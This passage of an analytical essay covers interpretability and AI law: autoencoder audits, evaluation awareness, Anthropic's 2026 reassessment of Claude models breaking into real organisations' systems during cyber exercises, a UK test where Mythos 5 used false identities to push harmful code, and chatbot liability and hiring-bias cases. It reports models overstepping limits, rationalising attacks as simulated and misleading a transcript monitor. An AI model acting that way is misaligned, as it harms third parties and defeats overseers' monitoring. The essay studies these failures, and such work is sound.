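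The auditor was an AI agent that could question the model and use tools. Without access to the training data, it found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3 per cent when it had only other tools. Those conditions are close to an outside auditor's, who rarely has a company's training data. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

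The auditor still missed the motive at least 85 per cent of the time, and the result depended on which layer of the model was examined. An autoencoder applied to a later layer often identified individual biases but not the motive behind them. If such an audit found no hidden motive, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model had none.

### Whether the descriptions are true

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text Claude has just read. In the carrot example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* summarises Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6: 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent about details. Researchers can check those claims against the text, but not a claim that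 Claude suspects it is being tested. Anthropic therefore advises looking for themes that recur across several tokens and confirming them by other methods.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in which researchers had Claude write false descriptions for a verbalizer's initial training. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft had begun in Portuguese fishing villages. After full training, 99.3 per cent of the autoencoder's claims were false, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on honest guesses.

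This result shows that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that a description is true. The result may arise partly because Claude usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may carry much of what the reconstructor needs. The small model is also a poor guide to Anthropic's larger ones, because even its honestly trained autoencoder made accurate claims only 7.6 per cent of the time. In a more encouraging experiment, the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every example, and further training removed it almost at once because it didn't help the reconstructor.

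*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses each claim in a description separately instead of relying on the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld give a general reason for doing so in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A description may contain enough information to identify an activation but still be wrong about what the activation does, much as "the man drinking champagne" can identify the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

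A verbalizer may also make inferences of its own, an objection researchers had raised about powerful probes. If an activation encodes a chemistry question with four options, the verbalizer could infer that the question comes from a test, whether or not Claude had made that inference. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* that earlier methods of describing activations could pass the usual benchmarks without access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their benchmarks too. Their experiments with edited descriptions are stronger evidence, but these concerned rhymes and rewards, not evaluation awareness.

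More training doesn't stop these descriptions from including unsupported claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with further training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in its own models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that long training can worsen performance on some auditing tasks, but they also reduced false claims by extending the method.

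### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests. It behaves harmfully at a rate of r when it recognises a test and at a rate of u when it does not. The tests then measure

a × r + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model behaves harmfully 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested, and never when it does. Its harmful rate in tests will be 7.4 per cent if it recognises 26 per cent of them, but only 1 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent. In ordinary use, where it hardly ever thinks it is being tested, the rate will be close to 10 per cent in either case.

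Evaluators can exclude runs in which a model writes that it has noticed a test, but they don't know which runs to exclude when it recognizes a test without saying so. Such unspoken recognition weakens any rule that treats test results as evidence of how a model will behave after release, including the risk assessment duties in the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. A regulator could respond by asking for more realistic tests, estimates of unspoken recognition and monitoring of ordinary use.

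This argument doesn't require a model to know, in any strong sense, that it is being tested. If a model merely behaves better whenever a prompt is neatly formatted, the results will mislead a regulator in the same way. The argument does require r and u to differ, and they may not. For example, a model that recognises a programming benchmark may write the same code as it would for a customer.

Test results can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may take harmful actions because it expects nobody to get hurt. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its models' behaviour in July 2026, although those models were acting on the real internet.

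### Anthropic's explanation of the July incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Each model had been working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a fictional target to find hidden information. Each had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left a connection open.

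Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software and set-up in which a model runs. The company argued that the models had been told they were offline and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. The distinction matters because closing the connection corrects an operational failure but not a fault in the model, which would remain wherever people use the model.

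Some facts in the same announcement didn't fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. Anthropic acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of failure was not perfectly sharp, and that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what the company wanted. Anthropic inferred what the models believed from their written reasoning.

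### Question 16

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of Congress sent Amodei a letter with 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In the sixteenth, they challenged the inference from what the models wrote to what they believed. They cited Anthropic's own paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which they summarised as finding that written reasoning often omits the factors that drive a model's behaviour.

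The members asked whether Anthropic had tested the stated belief using "activation probes, interpretability tooling, eval-awareness classifiers, or counterfactual re-runs". If not, they asked what made "a transcript-only inference strong enough to carry the classification". By leaving out the words "closer to", they made Anthropic's position seem slightly firmer than it was, but their objection was sound. Unlike the supporters of SB 1047 two years earlier, these legislators asked for evidence about model internals, and they wanted to use it to check one factual claim by one company.

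The same day, Casar's office published a letter asking the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 lawmakers also wrote to OpenAI, whose models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that it mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about their results. He quoted the company's statement that Mythos 5 had "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" after correctly recognising that its plan might be a real attack. In Casar's view, the question about other evidence had asked the company to rule out exactly this possibility. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

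By then Anthropic had begun to change its account. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had not yet established how far the models had realised that the internet was real, and that it was re-running the models and examining their internal states to find out.

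### What the re-runs showed

On 9 September Anthropic published a long assessment that withdrew its strong claim about what Claude believed. The company wrote that it should not have made such a claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It described the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. It also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it had not yet studied as closely.

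Most of the new evidence came from resampling, in which the researchers restarted a model partway through the record of an incident, edited what it had just seen, and counted how often it carried on. If Claude attacked because it believed the target was fake, evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way |
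| Mythos 5 | Added an explicit statement that the connection led to the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal research model | Made its reasoning begin with a statement that the target was real | It backed off in 100% of runs, compared with 5.5% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged with the target in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
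| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It engaged with the target in about 23% of runs, mostly just reading information |

The evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real but treated the attack as part of the exercise, so only evidence about permission made much difference. A belief that the situation was simulated therefore could not explain all three incidents, even if the models reported their beliefs honestly.

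Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1 per cent of them. The model could recognise signs of the real internet, but something about the long task led it to interpret them differently.

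Part of the cause may have been Mythos 5's tendency to continue what it had already started. A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise stopped the model in 90 per cent of re-runs when it came last in the model's input, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

The re-runs undermined another claim from July. Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism" partly because its newest model, the internal research model, stopped once it recognised a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Anthropic now wrote that the original decision to stop might have been luck.

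These experiments have limits. Edited records don't perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and a model restarted in the middle of an attack may continue because of the earlier text in the record. AI graders also classified most of the results. Anthropic had more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, and its main conclusion depends on such comparisons.

### What the activations added

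Anthropic used two tools, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens, to examine the models' activations during the incidents. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Like the Jacobian lens, it produces single words instead of sentences.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens detected words expressing uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in connection with 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

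This might mean that Mythos 5 internally represented the environment as possibly simulated but did not write that down. But autoencoders invent details, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for cases in which the environment really was simulated. Without that figure, nobody can tell how many of the 44 descriptions to expect by chance. Anthropic also reports no attempt to change the activations, so even if they contained this information, the analysis doesn't show that it affected what Mythos 5 did.

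The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation when they interrupted the record and asked Mythos 5 whether it was doing harm. For 103 of the 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, the autoencoder produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the autoencoder may simply have described the text, since Mythos 5 was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

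Anthropic concluded that its interpretability results were inconclusive on their own and only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic still trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This ranking is surprising because Anthropic had just withdrawn a claim in the same assessment for relying on written reasoning alone, but it was now checking such statements against other evidence.

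Anthropic's change of position is well documented, but research on model internals contributed little to it. The re-runs and a closer reading of the transcripts would have undermined the July claim on their own. Casar and the other members had asked about re-runs as well as probes, so their question was a good one even though the probing settled nothing. It is less clear whether their letter caused the change. Anthropic was already discussing an outside review on 30 July, and it attributes the new conclusion to its fuller investigation.

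### The British incident and the outside reviews

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed that, during its own tests, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or evaluation awareness. If they behaved better only because they recognised a test, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic had faced a similar difficulty in its September assessment. In simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per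 cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Their results could overstate the danger in real situations, or they could reveal a habit of dismissing evidence, which would be just as harmful there.

Anthropic had also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the broader access that the company announced in October. Four days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was fairly brief and separate from the investigation. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal August report, without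 the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

### What "belief" means here, and what should depend on it

One interpretation of Mythos 5's behaviour is that it assigned a probability to its target being real and would stop only if that probability exceeded a threshold. Suppose the threshold was 0.5, signs of realism raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.4, and an explicit statement that the target was real raised it almost to 1. The model would then write more about the danger after seeing the signs but continue until it read the statement, which is roughly what happened in Anthropic's re-runs.

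On this interpretation, Mythos 5 could have sincerely thought that it was probably in a simulation and still have been reckless, because it set too high a threshold for how likely a real target had to be before it would stop. A person who saw a 5 per cent chance that a gun was loaded would not point it at someone and pull the trigger. At one point in the record, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent instead of stopping.

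That exchange supports a less flattering interpretation, that the talk of simulation was mainly a justification for the attack and did little to cause it. Mythos 5 also answered inconsistently, admitting possible harm in 27 per cent of cases when the researchers described its answer as a private note and in 13 per cent otherwise. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* includes coherence and use among its proposed tests for belief. Mythos 5's supposed belief does poorly on coherence, and it is unclear whether it meets the test of use. There may be no single answer to what the model believed, since separate copies with the same weights judged the same evidence differently when they saw it without the rest of the record.

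Responsibility for the incidents can be assigned without settling whether Claude knew it was being tested. Anthropic and Irregular left the connection open, failed to verify it and did not say which systems were off limits. The affected organisations needed to know about the attacks whether or not Claude had meant any harm. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic also made two versions and chose the one without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because employees found it easier to use. Anthropic now regards that choice as a mistake. A court or regulator could judge each of these decisions by what the people involved knew at the time.

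A model's belief matters more to a legal duty that concerns deception, such as the duty in SB 53 to report certain incidents. Anthropic did not find evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, but the model's written reasoning still misled an automated system that Anthropic uses to review transcripts. The system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning's talk of simulation led the system to treat them as causing no real harm. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. Engineers would have to fix that weakness whether the model was lying, rationalising or sincerely mistaken.

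A company that excuses an incident by citing what its model believed should have to support that claim with more than the model's own words. Re-running the model with different evidence is a reasonable minimum, because it tests whether the supposed belief affected what the model did. Outsiders need access to the model to do this, not just transcripts. For an unreleased model such as Anthropic's internal research model, they can get that access only with the company's cooperation or under a law that requires it.

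## Explanation, intent, discrimination and misuse: which rules need models to represent meaning

Members of Congress could challenge Anthropic's account of the July incidents because the account relied on what Claude believed. Few legal disputes about AI depend on what a model believed. When a credit check, a chatbot or a hiring system harms someone, that person usually takes action against a company, and the result depends on what the company did or what its system produced. But some rules require reasons for a decision or proof of a state of mind, and evidence about a model's internals could matter in applying those rules.

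### What a refused customer is owed

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had been made, the agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

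The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", because people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this duty, since the person affected could not easily understand either. The company cannot refuse because the calculation is too complicated to explain. To protect a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

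An expert appointed by a Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor and a list of scores covering a year. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it might be enough just to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A lender can do this for a language model without looking inside it, by changing one fact in an application and running the model again. But changing one fact at a time can mislead. Suppose a model approves only people who earn at least €25,000 and have lived at their address for two years, and an applicant fails both conditions. Changing only the income or only the length of residence doesn't change the refusal, so the lender would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination of facts would reveal the mistake, but ten yes-or-no facts already give 1,024 combinations,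 and a written application contains many more than ten facts.

The lender could instead ask the model for its reasons and forward the answer, but the word "actually" in the ruling makes that risky. Claude misdescribed how it had added two numbers, and a model's account of a refused loan could be just as wrong. Tracing the calculation inside the model might expose the error, but the result would still need translating, because a list of neurons would be of little use to CK. Orgad and colleagues give the similar example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active.

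The ruling therefore entitles people to an account of the procedure that actually produced the result. It doesn't require the model to have reasons as a loan officer does. If researchers proved that a model had no concept of creditworthiness, CK could still demand to know which of her data had counted against her. If nobody could explain a model's decisions intelligibly, the company would still have a duty to explain them, so it might have to use a simpler system.

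Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk systems, for example to assess credit or select job applicants. It covers significant decisions based on the system's output, even if a person makes the final choice, and applies where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank can describe the system's role from its own records. But if an employee simply followed the model's recommendation, explaining the main elements of the decision raises the same difficulty as in CK's case.

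### What a chatbot "knew"

The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025.

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge found no actual malice because OpenAI had made substantial efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. The judge also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, that Walters had suffered no damage, and that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit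 Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge measured OpenAI against an industry standard that OpenAI largely sets itself. That criticism is fair, but it concerns the company's conduct, and none of the findings required the judge to decide what ChatGPT represented internally.

A truth direction could not have shown that ChatGPT knew its answer was false. The lawsuit was newer than the model's information, so the model's activations could not have recorded what the suit said. A probe might have shown that the model was guessing, which is closer to recklessness than to knowledge. For older and better-known facts, the evidence would still be weak, because a truth probe may track only what people commonly believe. Even a perfect probe would reveal only the model's internal state, while the legal test concerns the defendant's state of mind.

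In a later case, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 outputs that falsely linked him to crimes and sexual misconduct. Google doesn't contend that the outputs were true. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case but wrote that actual malice must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. Starbuck alleges that Google's legal department received two written notices from him before any of the 22 outputs appeared. If the responsible people read the notices and did nothing, that would be evidence of malice regardless of what Google's models represent.

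Adams also let Starbuck rely, for now, on a claim that depends on the model's internals. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google asked the court to disregard the alleged admission, but Adams would not rule out that the AI "can review and understand its own programming and design" and had reported it accurately. At this early stage, a Delaware plaintiff only has to describe something that could conceivably be true.

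The law professor Eugene Volokh had already called such admissions "red herrings" in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), and doubted that they were evidence at all. Interpretability research gives him some support. Lindsey's experiments on injected thoughts tested only whether Claude could report its current activations, and it did so unreliably. Knowing why its developers had designed it in a certain way would be a different ability. According to Starbuck, Google's AI also stated that exactly 2,843,917 users had received false claims about him. Google's records would be much better evidence on both points, and Starbuck's lawyers can now ask for them.

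Probes could still produce evidence about people. If a company's detector flagged an answer as probably false and the engineers who saw the warning did nothing, the logs would help show what the engineers knew.

German courts may not need to ask what a model believed if they treat its output as the company's own words. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reports that a Munich court did this with Google's AI-written search summaries and held the company liable for false claims in them. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

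The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defended a general version of this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards such as reasonable care. Hal Ashton, in *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022), is more concerned about offences defined by intent. In the United States, for example, a trader commits "spoofing" by placing an order while intending to cancel it, but not by cancelling after a change of mind. A trading program might learn to spoof even though nobody at the firm wanted it to. Ashton therefore proposes definitions of intent that investigators could apply to an algorithm.

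This is the best case for using evidence about a model's internals to establish intent. Features for a planned rhyme were active before Claude wrote the line, and investigators might similarly find that a program had planned the cancellation when it placed the order. But they would also have to show that the plan affected the order. Legislators could remove the need to prove intent by making firms responsible for suspicious patterns of cancelled orders.

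### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote.

In her answer, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia called the chatbots "machines without sentience or cognition" and argued that protection requires an intention behind the expression. Bender and Koller's theory of meaning also requires communicative intent. The company replied that its chatbots produced "pure speech" and that the court therefore didn't need to find any intent to convey a message.

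In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage". She still let the company invoke its users' right to receive information, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The free-speech organisation FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the order overlooked "the inherent expressiveness of LLMs". No appeals court ruled on the question, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

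Garcia's argument would fail if chatbots had communicative intentions. The argument from users' rights would hold either way, because a reader can have an interest in receiving a text whatever produced it. A third possibility is that developers express something through their choices about what a chatbot should say. Evidence of that would be in the company's instructions and training decisions, and a feature found in the model's activations would add little.

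### Race and gender in hiring

American employment law contains rules about reasons and rules about outcomes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject people because of their race or sex. It also restricts practices that disproportionately exclude a group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about outcomes, but it did not repeal the statute.

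In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how language models treat job applicants. They gave the models real CVs from the IT sector, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

In simple prompts, the warnings worked, and the differences in interview rates were about two percentage points or less. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. In Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women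 over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference. Title VII also protects White and male applicants, so the direction of the bias would not be a legal defence.

Under a rule about outcomes, how much a 12-point gap matters depends on the overall selection rates. Under a rule of thumb in 1978 federal guidelines, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. If a model selects 40 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another, the ratio is 40 / 52 = 0.77, which fails. At 70 and 82 per cent, the ratio is 0.85, which passes. An auditor can calculate these figures from the decisions alone.

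Even when a rule concerns the reasons for a decision, lawyers can often show that race made a difference without examining the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed only the candidate's apparent race or gender. These paired CVs are strong evidence that race or gender was a reason for the decision. Claude's written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

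Deleting names doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers used anonymous CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The reason is less clear here, because colleges also differ in prestige and other ways.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open-weight models. They used a separate set of artificial examples to calculate the average activation for each group, r₊ and r₋. From the difference between them, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, they derived a direction u of length 1. They then found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

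b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

Finally, they moved every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and an applicant's CV produces v = (3, 1), which scores 2.6 along u. If the two groups score 3 and 1 on average, b is 2. The edit gives

v′ = (3, 1) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 0.52)

which scores exactly 2. Every other applicant also ends up with a score of 2, so later calculations can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer. Setting the scores to zero instead had badly damaged some of the models.

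After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit also reduced bias linked to colleges, although the researchers had derived the directions from other signals of race. This is good evidence that the models were responding partly to race and not just to prestige, but it isn't proof, because the directions could also carry other information that correlates with race in the artificial examples.

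The experiment covered only part of a real hiring process. Most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the researchers compared only Black candidates with White candidates and men with women. They tested commercial models for bias but did not edit them.

The repair also raises a legal question, because Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores on the basis of race or sex. The edit applies one formula to everyone, but it moves each applicant's activation by a different amount, depending on how strongly the activation suggests one group or the other. A court might compare this to changing test scores, or to covering the name on a CV. The CV comparison seems better, since the edit hides information about race instead of rewarding or penalising anyone for it, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

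As with the parrots paper's warning about encoded bias, none of this depends on whether the model represents race in the philosophers' sense.

### What a model can do

Rules on dangerous capabilities depend even less on whether models represent meaning. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 counts expert-level help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among its catastrophic risks, whether or not the model understands the science involved.

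Anthropic applied a threshold of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, though it had not established this.

Even proposals that use the word "understanding" can define it by performance. Nay and Daily (2022), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy*, want AI systems to learn human values from legislation. They would credit a model with understanding if, after training only on law from before the GDPR, it could use the GDPR's text to judge correctly whether a privacy policy complied. They explicitly set aside the model's internal structure.

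The opposing view is that tests of performance can't support the promises regulators want to make. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compare AI tests with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because physics connects force with deceleration:

F = m × a

No comparable theory connects a language model's test results with its later behaviour. In one example, a regulator tests whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests, but every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help". A toy that simply refuses any request containing "help" passes, yet it still gives bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without using that word. The proposed safeguards are human oversight of all high-risk uses and clear warnings about possible failures in other uses.

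Their argument depends on what people know about models, so a rich internal world model would not answer it unless engineers could use that structure to predict behaviour. The argument also goes too far in places, because statistics can support a limited promise without a theory of causes. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent, so a model that passes all 3,000 probably fails less than once in a thousand similar requests. This estimate applies only to similar requests, and someone who wants to misuse a model will look for requests unlike those in the test.

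Examining a model's internals might help most with showing that it lacks an ability. Orgad and colleagues ask whether testing from outside can ever find all backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences to try. A researcher who can examine the activations might find the mechanism without guessing the trigger. The same access could reveal an ability that a model conceals during tests. As with any audit of internals, though, finding no sign of an ability would lower the estimated risk without ruling the ability out. Finding knowledge of pathogens inside a model also would not establish that it can guide someone through making a weapon, so evaluators would still need to test what it can do.

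In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread over decades. They want governments to make society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A model often can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's, because the request doesn't show who sent it. They therefore favour defences outside the model, such as email filters.

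This argument doesn't depend on whether models understand the request, because a human copywriter who understood every word of it would lack the same information. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change is a separate claim, and it could be wrong without weakening the case for email filters. Their position is more open to challenge on models that behave well in tests and badly afterwards, which they regard as an engineering problem to be solved during development and use. If engineers couldn't detect such behaviour from outside the model, solving the problem might require evidence about the model's internals, which the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme doesn't need.
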